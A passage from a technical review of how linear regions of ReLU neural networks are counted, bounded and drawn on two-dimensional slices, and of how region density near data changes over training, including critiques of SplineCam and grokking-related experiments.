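If these changes sum to less than the absolute pre-activation at the centre of the ball, the neuron keeps its sign. Let $C$ be the number of neurons, over all layers, for which the algorithm cannot rule out a sign change. The ball contains at most $2^C$ activation patterns, since only those $C$ signs can change.

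When $C = 0$ the bound is exact, because the whole ball lies in one region. It is also exact when $C = 1$, unless a boundary only touches the ball. In that case all the layers before the one uncertain neuron act as a single affine map on the ball, so some point of the ball reaches the limit on that neuron's pre-activation.

For larger $C$ the bound can be loose, because adding up absolute changes ignores cancellation between them and because some of the $2^C$ sign combinations may not occur. In the small network at (1, 0.5), with the second-layer neuron's ReLU included, a radius of 0.04 gives $C = 1$ and a bound of two regions, which is correct. At a radius of 0.1 the algorithm gives $C = 3$ and a bound of eight, but the disc contains only four regions.

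The two methods together bound the number of neurons with a boundary in the ball of radius $r$. The number is at least the count from Humayun and colleagues' procedure, whose points all lie in the ball, and at most $C$. In the same example, both counts are 3 at a radius of 0.1, so the true number is 3. At 0.04, the count along the coordinate axes is 0 and $C$ is 1. The true number is 1, because the first neuron's boundary is about 0.035 away.

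Zhu and colleagues give a running time of order $m^2 s$ for $s$ layers of $m$ neurons, counting the addition of two vectors as one step. They tested the algorithm on a very small problem, using networks with two or three hidden layers trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. They used a radius of 0.4, which they considered small enough for the bound to be tight. I expect the bound to quickly become less useful in deep networks, except at tiny radii, because the worst-case changes in each layer feed into the next layer's worst case.

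### Counting along a path

Counting the linear regions along a path is much easier than counting those in a ball, because the path crosses them one after another. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) place $k$ evenly spaced points on a closed path around a data point, record the activation pattern at each, and add up the neurons that change sign between consecutive points. They identify regions by activation pattern, following Maithra Raghu and co-workers, who had studied networks with random weights.

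The path interpolates between horizontally shifted copies of the image, which keeps it close to realistic inputs. Shifting a digit changes many pixels at once, so the path covers far larger distances than a ball of radius 0.005, and in directions that matter for images.

The result is exact if the pattern changes at most once between neighbouring points. Adding up each neuron's sign changes is somewhat less sensitive to coarse sampling than counting distinct patterns. In the small network, the segment from (0.62, 0.3) to (0.82, 0.3) passes through three first-layer regions. Checking only the two endpoints finds two distinct patterns and misses the region in between, but two neurons have changed sign, which is the correct number of crossings. The sum is wrong only if a neuron changes sign and then changes back between two sampled points.

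Novak and colleagues also counted sign changes along ellipses through three MNIST training images. The changes were rarer near each image, but evenly spread along random ellipses. Paths through three images of the same digit crossed fewer boundaries than paths through different digits. Across 2,160 networks that all fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, the number of sign changes did not generally correlate with the gap between training and test performance, because it depends so strongly on the number of neurons.

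The regions along a line can also be found without sampling. Hanin and Rolnick computed them exactly by working out how each layer splits the pieces left by the previous layers. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* describes a faster method that also runs on an 18-layer ResNet. Inside one region, every pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the line, so one division per neuron gives the step at which its pre-activation reaches zero. The algorithm takes the shortest such step, crosses into the next region and repeats the calculation. It finds every region longer than a minimum step, set to $10^{-6}$ in the experiments.

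### Boundaries where little changes

Region counts don't distinguish slight bends from sharp ones, so *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* proposes absolute deviation as an alternative. This is the area between the network's output along a segment and the straight line joining its outputs at the two ends. If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has one bend, in the middle, where its slope changes by $\Delta$, the area is $\Delta/8$. A slope change of 1 gives 0.125, and a slope change of 0.01 gives 0.00125.

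The experiments compared the two measures on closed paths around 1,024 training images, each path joining eight shifted copies of an image. The number of regions on a path correlated only weakly with its deviation, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27 depending on the architecture and training setup. This suggests that region counts are not a good stand-in for nonlinearity.

The contrast is sharper with random labels, because a network has to learn a more irregular function to fit them. Absolute deviation was higher on at least 99% of the paths when some or all of the labels were random. The region count rose on 78% to 100% of the paths for the ResNet, but on almost none for VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network without shortcut connections. Using region counts to detect label noise could therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the architecture.

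This is strong evidence against using region counts to compare differently trained networks, but weaker evidence against using them to follow one network over time. Trained networks had higher region counts than their own initializations on 79% to 100% of the paths, and higher absolute deviation on nearly all of them.

One weakness of absolute deviation is that multiplying a classifier's final outputs by ten makes the deviation ten times as large, although the predicted classes stay the same. The measure is also defined only along a path. The paper presents it as a standard for evaluating region counts, not as a new predictor of test performance.

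### Distance to the nearest boundary

The simplest question to ask about a data point is how far it can move before it leaves its region. Hanin and Rolnick give the answer as

$$\min_i \frac{|z_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\lVert\nabla z_i(\mathbf{x})\rVert},$$

with the minimum taken over all neurons. For a single neuron beyond the first layer, this ratio can be wrong, because its boundary may bend before it gets there. In the small network at (1, 0.5), the ratio for the second-layer neuron is 0.1, but its boundary is only 0.075 away, on the far side of the third neuron's line. The minimum is right all the same. Up to the nearest boundary the whole network is affine, so nothing has bent yet. Here the minimum is 0.035 and belongs to the first neuron.

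Rescaling a neuron multiplies the numerator and denominator of its ratio by the same factor, so this measure, unlike the expected boundary density, does not depend on the scale of the weights. It also requires no radius or noise level.

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance to the nearest boundary at 10,000 random points for networks of several sizes during training on MNIST. The average stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, and points from the training or test set gave similar results. But distances within a single network varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to any particular image. The measure also doesn't count boundaries beyond the nearest one, so a point with one boundary at a distance of 0.01 gets about the same value as a point with a hundred boundaries just past 0.01.

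### Comparison

The last column of the table shows whether a measure can change when one rescales a neuron's weights without changing the network's function.

| Measure | What it counts | Where | Cost | Exact? | Depends on parameter scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-crossing count (Humayun and colleagues) | Neurons that change sign | Corner points around an input | One forward pass per corner | Lower bound on the boundaries in the neighbourhood | No |
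| Expected boundary density (Patel and Montúfar) | Boundary per unit volume, averaged over bias noise | At data points | Gradient of every neuron, per point and noise draw | Estimate from samples; an upper bound without the path factor | Yes |
| Local upper bound (Zhu and colleagues) | Possible activation patterns, $2^C$ | Ball around an input | One pass through the layers, of order $m^2 s$ by their reckoning | For $C = 0$ or 1; otherwise an upper bound | No |
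| Sampled path count (Novak and colleagues) | Sign changes between neighbouring points | Closed path near an input | One forward pass per sampled point | If the points are close enough together; otherwise it can be too low | No |
| Adaptive path count (*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*) | Regions crossed | Line segments between shifted images | One forward pass per region | For regions longer than the minimum step | No |
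| Absolute deviation (*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*) | Area between the output and a straight line | Same segments | As for the adaptive path count | Up to the same minimum step | No, but it grows with the size of the outputs |
| Distance to the nearest boundary (Hanin and Rolnick) | Distance to the edge of the current region | At an input | Gradient of every neuron, per point | Yes | No |

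## Drawing the regions on a two-dimensional slice

The measures described so far reduce the surroundings of a data point to one number. A drawing of the regions also shows where their boundaries crowd together, which way they run and how close the decision boundary is to the point. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so the usual approach is to draw the regions on a flat, two-dimensional slice through the input space.

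### The plane through three data points

Three images $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ that do not lie on one line determine a plane. Its points are

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{a} + u(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}) + v(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a}),$$

and the images themselves sit at $(u,v)$ = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On this plane, a first-layer neuron has the pre-activation

$$z = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+\beta) + u\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}) + v\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a}),$$

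which is an affine function of $u$ and $v$. Unless the neuron's hyperplane is parallel to the slice, its boundary therefore appears as a straight line. The later layers work as before, so on the slice a network with 784 inputs is just a network with two inputs and different first-layer weights. To keep distances and areas true, one replaces $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{a}$ with two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the same plane.

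The slice shows cross-sections of the full regions. Each region is convex, so a plane either misses it or cuts it in a single polygon, and each activation pattern appears at most once in the drawing.

### How SplineCam computes the regions

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute the exact partition inside a polygon on such a plane, usually a square. The method works through the network layer by layer:

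1. Restrict the first layer to the plane, which gives one line per neuron, and keep the lines that cross the polygon.
2. Compute every point where two lines cross or a line meets the polygon's edge. These points are the nodes of a graph. Sorting them along each line and joining neighbours gives the graph's edges.
3. Extract the faces of the graph, which are the regions of the first layer.
4. In each face, the first layer's output is an affine function $A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$. Substitute it into the next layer's pre-activations, so that the boundary of a neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $\beta$ becomes the line $\mathbf{w}\cdot(A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})+\beta=0$ within that face.
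5. Treat each face as a new polygon, cut it with these lines, and continue through the remaining layers.
6. Project the output neuron's boundary into the final faces in the same way. This is the decision boundary of a two-class network.

To extract the faces in step 3, the algorithm starts from an edge on the rim of the polygon, removes it and searches for the shortest path between its two ends. The path and the removed edge enclose a face. The algorithm then adds the path's edges to a queue and repeats the search from each one. It may use a rim edge only once, but it may use an edge inside the polygon twice, once in each direction, because that edge has a face on either side.

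The small network from earlier has two inputs, so it needs no slicing. On the square where $x$ and $y$ both run from 0 to 2, its three first-layer lines cross at (0.725, 0.275), (0.9, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.45). They meet the sides of the square at six more points, and with the four corners the graph has 13 nodes and 19 edges. If the search starts from the edge between (0.45, 0) and (1, 0), the shortest other path between its endpoints goes through (0.725, 0.275), so the first face is the triangle with the pattern + − −. Continuing from the triangle's other two edges eventually gives all seven regions.

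The second layer has one neuron, with pre-activation $s$. Each region gives a different line for the neuron's boundary, but most of these lines lie outside their own regions.

| Signs of $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | Line on which $s=0$ | Part inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| − − − | none, since $s$ is constant | none |
| + − − | $y = x - 0.15$ | none |
| − + − | $x + y = 1.3$ | (0.85, 0.45) to (0.875, 0.425) |
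| − − + | $y = 0.15$ | none |
| + + − | $y = 0.425$ | (0.875, 0.425) to (2, 0.425) |
| − + + | $x = 0.85$ | (0.85, 2) to (0.85, 0.45) |
| + + + | $y = 0.4$ | none |

The three pieces join into one bent boundary. From the top of the square, it runs down $x = 0.85$ to (0.85, 0.45), where it meets the third neuron's line and turns. It then cuts across the small triangle to (0.875, 0.425), turns again at the first neuron's line and runs to the right along $y = 0.425$. The boundary can't break at these lines because the network is continuous. It splits three of the seven regions in two, making ten regions in total.

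If the sign of $s$ decides the class, the points where $s = 0$ also form the decision boundary. In a deep two-class network, the decision boundary arises the same way and can bend wherever it crosses a boundary from an earlier layer. For networks with more classes, Humayun and colleagues mark the points where any two classes have equal probability. Some of these points are not on a decision boundary, because a third class can be more probable than both.

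These drawings often colour each region by the norm of its matrix $A$, which measures how steep the function is there. The colours distinguish steep areas from flat ones, but they can hide a sharp bend. For example, the function $|x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so both sides would get the same colour.

### What it costs

A set of $n$ lines has at most $n(n-1)/2$ crossings, so the numbers of nodes, edges and faces grow at most in proportion to $n^2$. With 1,000 lines, there can be at most 500,501 regions. Humayun and colleagues ran SplineCam on a random one-layer network with 1,000 neurons and 8,002 inputs, and it found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. This is about a quarter of the maximum because some lines miss the square and many others cross each other outside it.

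The method takes far longer per region on deep networks because it has to project every neuron of the next layer into every face. VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network with 138 million parameters, took about 7 minutes for 1,000 regions after training on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. That is roughly 400 times as long per region as in the one-layer network. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, which gives 262,144 neurons on images of 64 × 64 pixels. For the related network VGG11, the time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the square.

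These timings come from a machine with eight RTX 8000 graphics cards. The cards do the linear algebra, but the search for faces runs on a single processor thread unless the user distributes the faces over several threads. Most of the calculations also need double precision, which uses a lot of memory in large convolutional layers.

The theory behind SplineCam covers max-pooling, but the implementation leaves it out. In the VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues replaced the first max-pooling layer with average pooling and the later ones with convolutions that skip positions. The drawings are exact for these modified networks. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the lack of max-pooling and the restriction to two dimensions among the tool's limitations.

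### Comparing networks by their partitions

SplineCam returns the regions as polygons, so one can compare networks by the number and shape of their regions as well as by eye. Humayun and colleagues use the number of regions and the averages of their area, number of corners and eccentricity. Eccentricity here means the largest distance between two corners of a region divided by the smallest, not the graph measure used to test the boundary-crossing count.

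They compared fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

| Network | Data | Parameters | Regions | Average area | Average corners | Average eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 44,860 | 318 | 0.000314 | 4 | 1.02 billion |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 44,860 | 1,364 | 0.000499 | 4 | 360 million |
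| Convolutional | MNIST | 39,780 | 8,814 | 0.0000113 | 4 | 170 million |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 39,780 | 28,222 | 0.0000354 | 4 | 140 million |

The convolutional networks have more than 20 times as many regions, even though they have fewer parameters. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to weight reuse, because a convolution applies the same filter at many positions and each application cuts the input space again. This gives a convolutional network many more neurons per parameter, so the result fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that region counts mostly follow the number of neurons. It does not necessarily mean that convolutional networks learn more complicated functions.

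The average number of corners per region gives no information about the networks, because it is 4 whenever no three boundaries meet at a point. A crossing inside the square is a corner of four regions, the end of a boundary on a side is a corner of two, and each corner of the square belongs to one. If $n$ boundaries run from side to side and cross $I$ times, the regions have $4I + 4n + 4$ corners in total. There are $I + n + 1$ regions, so the average is 4. The small network has four boundaries and five crossings, which give ten regions and 40 corners. Closed boundaries do not change the average.

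When the square stays the same, the average area of the regions gives no information beyond their number, because the two multiply to the square's area. For MNIST the product is 0.1 for both networks. For Fashion-MNIST it is about 0.68 for one network and 1.00 for the other, although the paper describes the domain as the same, so one of these figures is probably wrong or leaves out part of the square. The eccentricities are so large that a few regions with one extremely short side probably dominate the averages, so a median would be easier to interpret.

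Humayun and colleagues trained VGG11 and VGG16 with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They then measured the density of linear regions on a randomly oriented square slice of input space through each of 90 TinyImageNet test images. Augmentation clearly raised the density in VGG11 but made less difference in VGG16, which had denser regions overall. Humayun and colleagues interpret the higher density as a sign of better generalization. However, the augmented VGG11 and VGG16 had different densities but about the same accuracy, 51%, so density is at best useful for comparing networks with the same architecture.

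The clearest link between density and task difficulty comes from networks with only two inputs, where the drawing covers the whole domain. Two networks, each with six layers of width 256, learned to output the distance to different outlines from the same picture, one simple and one convoluted. The network that learned the convoluted outline had a much finer partition. Humayun and colleagues also trained small networks to reproduce an image from pixel coordinates. When they passed the coordinates through periodic functions first, the boundaries of some neurons repeated across the picture, which may help explain why such networks learn faster.

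Researchers have also used SplineCam to draw slices of networks at different stages of training. Fahradyan and colleagues did this, and also redrew a last-layer slice after removing the largest activations.

### Other exact methods

Processing each region separately repeats some work. For example, the point (0.875, 0.425) in the small network lies on the border between two regions, so it is computed twice. In $D$ dimensions, up to $2^{D-1}$ regions can share an edge. Berzins (2023) avoids this repetition in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* by storing only corners and edges. For each neuron in turn, the method evaluates the pre-activation at every existing corner and finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs. It places a new corner on each of these edges, then joins the new corners that lie on a common face.

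For the second-layer neuron of the small network, this means evaluating $s$ at the 13 nodes of the first-layer graph. Only four of the 19 edges have opposite signs of $s$ at their ends. One of them runs from (0.725, 0.275), where $s$ is 0.3, to (0.9, 0.45), where $s$ is −0.05. Since $s$ is affine along the edge, it reaches zero six sevenths of the way along, at (0.875, 0.425). Each of the four edges gets a new corner where $s$ is zero, and three new edges connect these corners to form the bent boundary.

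Edge subdivision stores corners and edges, which suits graphics cards better than SplineCam's graph search. Berzins found it about 20 times faster on average in two-dimensional tests. It also works in higher dimensions, but the number of corners grows so quickly that it becomes impractical above eight dimensions, even for small networks. Berzins cites a count by Serra and co-workers in image space, where a network with 784 inputs and only 22 hidden neurons had on the order of ten million regions. The count took tens of hours on a server.

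Several later methods enumerate regions in the original input space. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, build on existing algorithms for hyperplane arrangements, and *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) does the enumeration in parallel.

A newer tool, *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026), starts from a bounded polytope, such as a box around a data point, and uses linear programming to find the neurons whose boundaries cross it. From the region that contains a chosen starting point, the algorithm crosses one face after another into neighbouring regions until it finds no new ones, then repeats the search for the next layer inside each region. The search reaches every region because any two regions inside a convex polytope can be connected by a straight line that, after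 a slight shift if necessary, crosses one boundary at a time. The tool handles batch normalization, pooling and shortcut connections.

The combinatorial problem remains in the original space. If $m$ boundaries of a layer cross a region in $d$ dimensions, Wei and colleagues give a bound of order $m(m+1)^d$ on the number of linear programs for that region. With hundreds of inputs, an exhaustive search is realistic only if few boundaries cross the box, since $m$ boundaries can make at most $2^m$ regions. Very small boxes around data points might meet this condition, and AffineLens could then check the boundary-crossing count directly.

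### Approximating the picture on a grid

The simplest way to draw the regions is to evaluate the network on a fine grid and give points with the same activation pattern the same colour. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) does this for networks with two inputs, trained on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. Of the four training methods it compares, ordinary supervised classification produced the most regions. Self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs, produced the largest regions on average.

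A grid misses regions that fit between its points. On the square from 0 to 2, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 441 points but finds only eight of the small network's ten regions. The other two lie between $y = 0.425$ and $y = 0.45$, where the grid has no row. A spacing of 0.01 finds all ten but needs 40,401 points. Because the missed regions are always small, missing them also distorts the average area. Balestriero and LeCun recommend exact enumeration over sampling for this reason.

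Networks with smooth activations such as GELU have no exact regions to draw, so in their 2024 paper on grokking, Humayun and colleagues computed the boundary-crossing count at every point of a grid and showed the counts as a heat map. They applied this to a 12-block GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare's text. The slice passes through three random training points in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model. They used a grid of 512 × 512 points and made a separate map for the fully connected layers of each block.

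With 25 directions, one such grid requires about 13 million forward passes. The maps cap all counts at 150, so they can't show differences within the densest areas. They also have the same weaknesses as the count. In particular, the random directions generally point out of the plane, so a grid point's count can include boundaries that pass near the slice without crossing it.

### What a slice leaves out

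A slice meets only a tiny share of the regions. The 32-neuron first layer divides the space of MNIST images into more than four billion regions, but a plane crosses at most 529 of them. The polygons also don't reliably show how large their regions are, because a region can be wide in the plane and very thin in another direction.

For the same reason, data points look further from the boundaries than they are. The nearest point of a first-layer boundary usually lies outside the slice. Within the slice, the distance is $|z|/\lVert\mathbf{w}_\parallel\rVert$, where $\mathbf{w}_\parallel$ is the part of the neuron's weight vector that lies in the plane. For a random plane in 784 dimensions, $\mathbf{w}_\parallel$ is only about $\sqrt{2/784} \approx 0.05$ times as long as $\mathbf{w}$, so a boundary 0.01 from an image would typically appear about 0.2 away. In a plane through three training images,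 the exaggeration may be smaller because trained weights tend to respond to differences between images.

Most points on the plane through three images also don't resemble natural images. Each point is a blend of the three, with weights that add up to 1. The centre of the triangle is one third of each image, and outside the triangle at least one weight is negative, so some pixels can fall outside the valid range. Humayun and colleagues sampled images from decision boundaries on such slices. Some samples between "top" and "trouser" were plausibly ambiguous, but some between the digits 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3. A clear 3 on the boundary can reveal that the boundary is badly placed. However, densely packed boundaries midway between three photographs affect inputs that the network would hardly ever receive.

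Slices of the same network can contain very different numbers of regions. For a network that distinguishes two breeds of cat, Humayun and colleagues drew three slices of equal area, each through a different set of images, and found 82,817, 119,895 and 60,455 regions. In the grokking paper, four equal-area slices of an MNIST network at a single training step contained between 32,018 and 123,156 regions, with the higher counts near the decision boundary. A difference between two drawings is therefore hard to interpret unless both show the same square of the same plane.

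In the SplineCam paper, Humayun and colleagues are more optimistic about small, randomly oriented slices. They placed 20 squares, each with an area of 0.005, around each of five TinyImageNet training images and computed the regions of a VGG11 in each square. The standard deviation of the average region area across orientations was 13 to 30 times smaller than the largest standard deviation of individual region areas within a square. They suggest that one slice per point may be enough.

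That comparison is weaker than it looks, because averages vary less than individual values. The mean of 400 independent areas has a standard deviation 20 times smaller than that of a single area. A better test would compare the variation between orientations with the average region area. Random orientations may also resemble one another simply because, like the random ellipses of Novak and colleagues, they rarely point towards other images.

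## How region density changes during training

Humayun and colleagues computed the boundary-crossing count repeatedly during training for several networks. They describe three phases:

1. A first fall, which begins at initialization.
2. A rise, during which neuron boundaries accumulate around training and test points. It generally lasts until the network fits the training data.
3. A late fall, during which the boundaries move away from training and test points. They call this region migration.

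### The main runs

The run described in most detail uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network made only of fully connected layers. It has four layers of width 200 and trains on 1,000 MNIST images, in batches of 200, for 100,000 steps. The late fall in region density begins at about step 10,000. One pass through the images takes five steps, so by then the network has seen each image about 2,000 times. Few people would normally train on MNIST for that long.

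The other main runs use convolutional networks (CNNs) on photographs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Training data | Radius | What the count does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 4 layers of width 200 | 1,000 MNIST images | 0.005 | Falls twice, the second time from about step 10,000 |
| CNN, 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | Clearly falls twice |
| Same type of CNN | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | Clearly falls twice |
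| ResNet18, narrow version with 16 filters | CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | Rises, then falls after test accuracy has levelled off |
| ResNet18, standard version | Imagenette | 0.0001 | Reaches a very high peak during the rise |

All five runs use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. None of them uses batch normalization, although most image networks of this kind do. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, is 0.01 for the MLP and zero for the others.

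The phases line up with accuracy differently across experiments. In the CNNs on CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy peak during the rise, as the three-phase description suggests. In the MNIST runs, both accuracies peak during the first fall, so the rise comes after the network has learned to classify its training images. The loss function may explain this. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, the original MNIST runs used squared error, which can keep shrinking after every predicted class is correct. The network may still be fitting its targets more closely during the rise. In a 12-layer GPT trained on Shakespeare's text, the count is near its peak after only 197 steps, and the late fall starts before test accuracy peaks.

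The rise also differs between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the count rises sharply around training images but not around test images or random points. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the curves for training and test images are almost identical, so the boundaries accumulate around natural images in general, including ones the network hasn't seen.

### Runs that lack a phase

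Humayun and colleagues state that they see three distinct phases in all their experiments, but some of their own runs lack one:

- When they multiplied the initial weights of an MNIST network by eight, a known way to delay generalization, there was no first fall.
- Very narrow MLPs start with so few boundaries near the data that the first fall is imperceptible.
- In the shallowest MNIST network, the late fall appears at a large radius but not at a small one. Humayun and colleagues infer that some boundaries very close to the training images stay there.
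- With batch normalization, the first fall disappears, and the late fall is weaker or absent.

At initialization, the random weights determine where the boundaries lie, and larger or more numerous weights change the starting density, so the first fall in density depends on the network's initialization. The rise is the most consistent phase. The late fall is common in networks without batch normalization, but whether it appears can depend on the radius used to measure density.

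### Where the boundaries go

The late fall in the count near the data can be called a migration only if there is evidence that boundaries accumulate elsewhere, because the total amount of boundary can change. A first-layer hyperplane can leave the range of valid pixel values, and a neuron in a later layer can lose its boundary altogether. For example, if all the later neuron's incoming weights are positive or zero and its bias is positive, its pre-activation is positive for every input.

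Late in training, the count falls around training images, test images, and random points drawn uniformly from the domain of the data. The boundaries are therefore not simply spreading from the images into the surrounding space. Humayun and colleagues concluded that the boundaries must be collecting away from all of these points, but the falling counts alone would also fit a general loss of boundaries.

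SplineCam drawings of the partition at different training steps, on a square through three MNIST training images, show where the boundaries collect. Late in training, large regions surround the three images and the boundaries crowd along the decision boundary. The plane is the same in every drawing, so the differences between them show change over time. An animation of the run shows the partition switching back and forth between configurations while more and more boundaries gather at the decision boundary.

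In a six-layer MLP, the boundaries of the later layers contribute most to this pattern because they can bend along with a curved decision boundary, whereas a first-layer hyperplane can follow one only for a short distance.

At step 95,381, the network with initial weights eight times the usual size has 123,156 and 88,362 regions in two squares near the decision boundary, and 33,273 and 32,018 in two squares away from it. The four squares have equal area, so the density is on average 3.2 times as high near the boundary.

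The density is uneven across the four squares, but all four counts come from the same training step, so they can't be used to tell when it became uneven. The two squares near the decision boundary differ by almost 35,000 regions, which is more than either of the distant squares contains. Counting regions in the same four squares before the late fall would show how much of the difference between squares arises during it.

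In the heat maps of the GPT model, the count at step 197 is very high, especially near the three training points. At step 372,759, the highest counts are away from these points, most clearly in the deeper blocks. This is good evidence that boundaries move away from the data in a language model too. The maps do not mark a decision boundary, so they cannot show that the boundaries move towards one.

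A more direct test would place probe points on the decision boundary. One can find such a point by taking two images with different predicted classes and repeatedly halving the segment between them, each time keeping the half whose ends have different predicted classes. If region boundaries migrate to the decision boundary, the count at these points should rise while the count at the data falls. One would need to find the points again at each checkpoint, because the decision boundary also moves.

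### Earlier and independent observations

Four years before the grokking paper, Zhu and colleagues used their upper bound on the number of regions in a ball to study small networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 4. They trained the networks for 20 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on small batches, and computed the bound every two epochs, repeating each experiment ten times.

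The bound fell in the first several epochs and then rose, around training images, test images and two kinds of random images. The distance to the nearest boundary increased and then decreased, so the bound's fall and rise are unlikely to have come only from changes in how tight it was. Both trends were clearer around real images than around random ones.

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues mention only that boundaries tend to move away from the training points. This movement occurs at the start of training and reverses later in their curves, so it is not an early observation of region migration. Their results match the first fall in density and the rise that follows. Their runs were far too short to include a late fall like the one in the MNIST run of Humayun and colleagues, which began after about 2,000 epochs.

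Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late drop in density with a different measure, the expected boundary density. They used a four-layer MLP of width 200 and 1,000 MNIST images. The initial weights were twice as large as under He initialization, a standard way to scale random weights in ReLU networks. The density also fell late in training with initial weights at the standard He scale and at three times that scale.

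The two measures have different weaknesses. The boundary-crossing count misses many nearby boundaries in high dimensions, and the expected boundary density can fall merely because the weights shrink. A late fall in both is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact of either measure. Patel and Montúfar also saw some evidence of a late fall on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but they caution that MLPs perform poorly on these datasets and that estimating the density there takes a lot of computation and memory.

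They also trained an MLP to predict two numbers from 100 correlated ones, a regression task with no classes and so no decision boundary. The density closely followed the local rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's output responds to small changes in the input. Across six runs, the correlation between density and rank ranged from 0.85 at the second layer to 0.985 at the fourth, and the rank dropped suddenly late in training. The density near data can therefore fall late in training even when there is no decision boundary for the region boundaries to move towards.

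Fahradyan and colleagues replicated the late fall in the widest range of models. They observed it in an MLP with shortcut connections on MNIST, a ResNet18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, two vision transformers and a GPT on Shakespeare's text. They also followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the count fell relatively earlier in training than in the small networks. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect this is because Pythia's training data is so much larger.

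These replications use the same counting procedure as the original experiments, so they test whether the late fall occurs in other architectures, not whether the procedure is sound. The late fall also appears in the Pythia models, whose training nobody prolonged to produce it, so the effect isn't confined to small datasets that a network revisits thousands of times.

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives a similar account of grokking. When the training error reaches zero, complexity is concentrated near the training samples. It then moves away from them, and the network generalizes when complexity reaches a minimum. This account relies on local complexity and on an entropy-based quantity that, in simple examples, equals the number of distinct linear regions. It divides training where the network fits its data, which is roughly the boundary between the rise and the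 late fall.

According to Patel and Montúfar, Cohan and co-workers reported in 2022 that region density also falls during training in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions from rewards. They measured density along trajectories through the state space. This result is harder to compare with those from the image experiments, where the data points stay fixed. As an agent learns, it visits different states and may move through them faster, so the density along its path can change even if no boundary moves.

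### What shifts the timing

Humayun and colleagues varied one setting at a time and recorded whether delayed robustness came earlier or later. For most of these settings, they also show how the count changes.

| Change | Network and data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20 to 2,000 | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
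| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | GPT, Shakespeare's text | Earlier |
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | MLP, MNIST | Earlier |
| Same increase, with random labels | MLP, MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MLP, MNIST | Later |
| Adding batch normalization | ResNet18 and CNN, CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

**Width and depth.** Larger networks reach the late fall sooner. In the MNIST experiments with three-layer MLPs, widening the network from 20 to 1,000 neurons per layer also made the rise start earlier and peak higher, as expected with more neurons to count. At a width of 2,000, however, the peak around training images was lower. Humayun and colleagues take this as a possible sign that very large networks regularize themselves, meaning that they don't become needlessly complex near the training data even without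 an explicit penalty.

Part of the effect of width may come from the optimizer. Adam changes each weight by a similar amount per step, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron with more inputs adds up more of these changes, so its pre-activation can move further in one step. Wider networks may therefore go through all the phases faster unless their learning rate is lowered.

CNNs with more layers reached a higher peak in region density. In deeper MLPs under ordinary MNIST training, density around the training images rose less abruptly and fell more steeply late in training.

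**Batch size.** A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy by averaging it over more images, and Humayun and colleagues suggest that this lets region migration start sooner. But they measure training time in steps, and a step with 512 images processes eight times as many images as a step with 64. If the late fall began after half as many steps, the network would still have processed four times as many images by then, so comparing by images processed could reverse the result.

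**Amount of data.** Training on more MNIST images makes the late fall in region density come earlier when the labels are correct, but lengthens the rise and postpones the fall when the labels are random. The number of images alone therefore can't explain the timing, which seems to depend on how much the network has to memorize. The earlier fall with correct labels agrees with the explanation that Fahradyan and colleagues suggest for Pythia.

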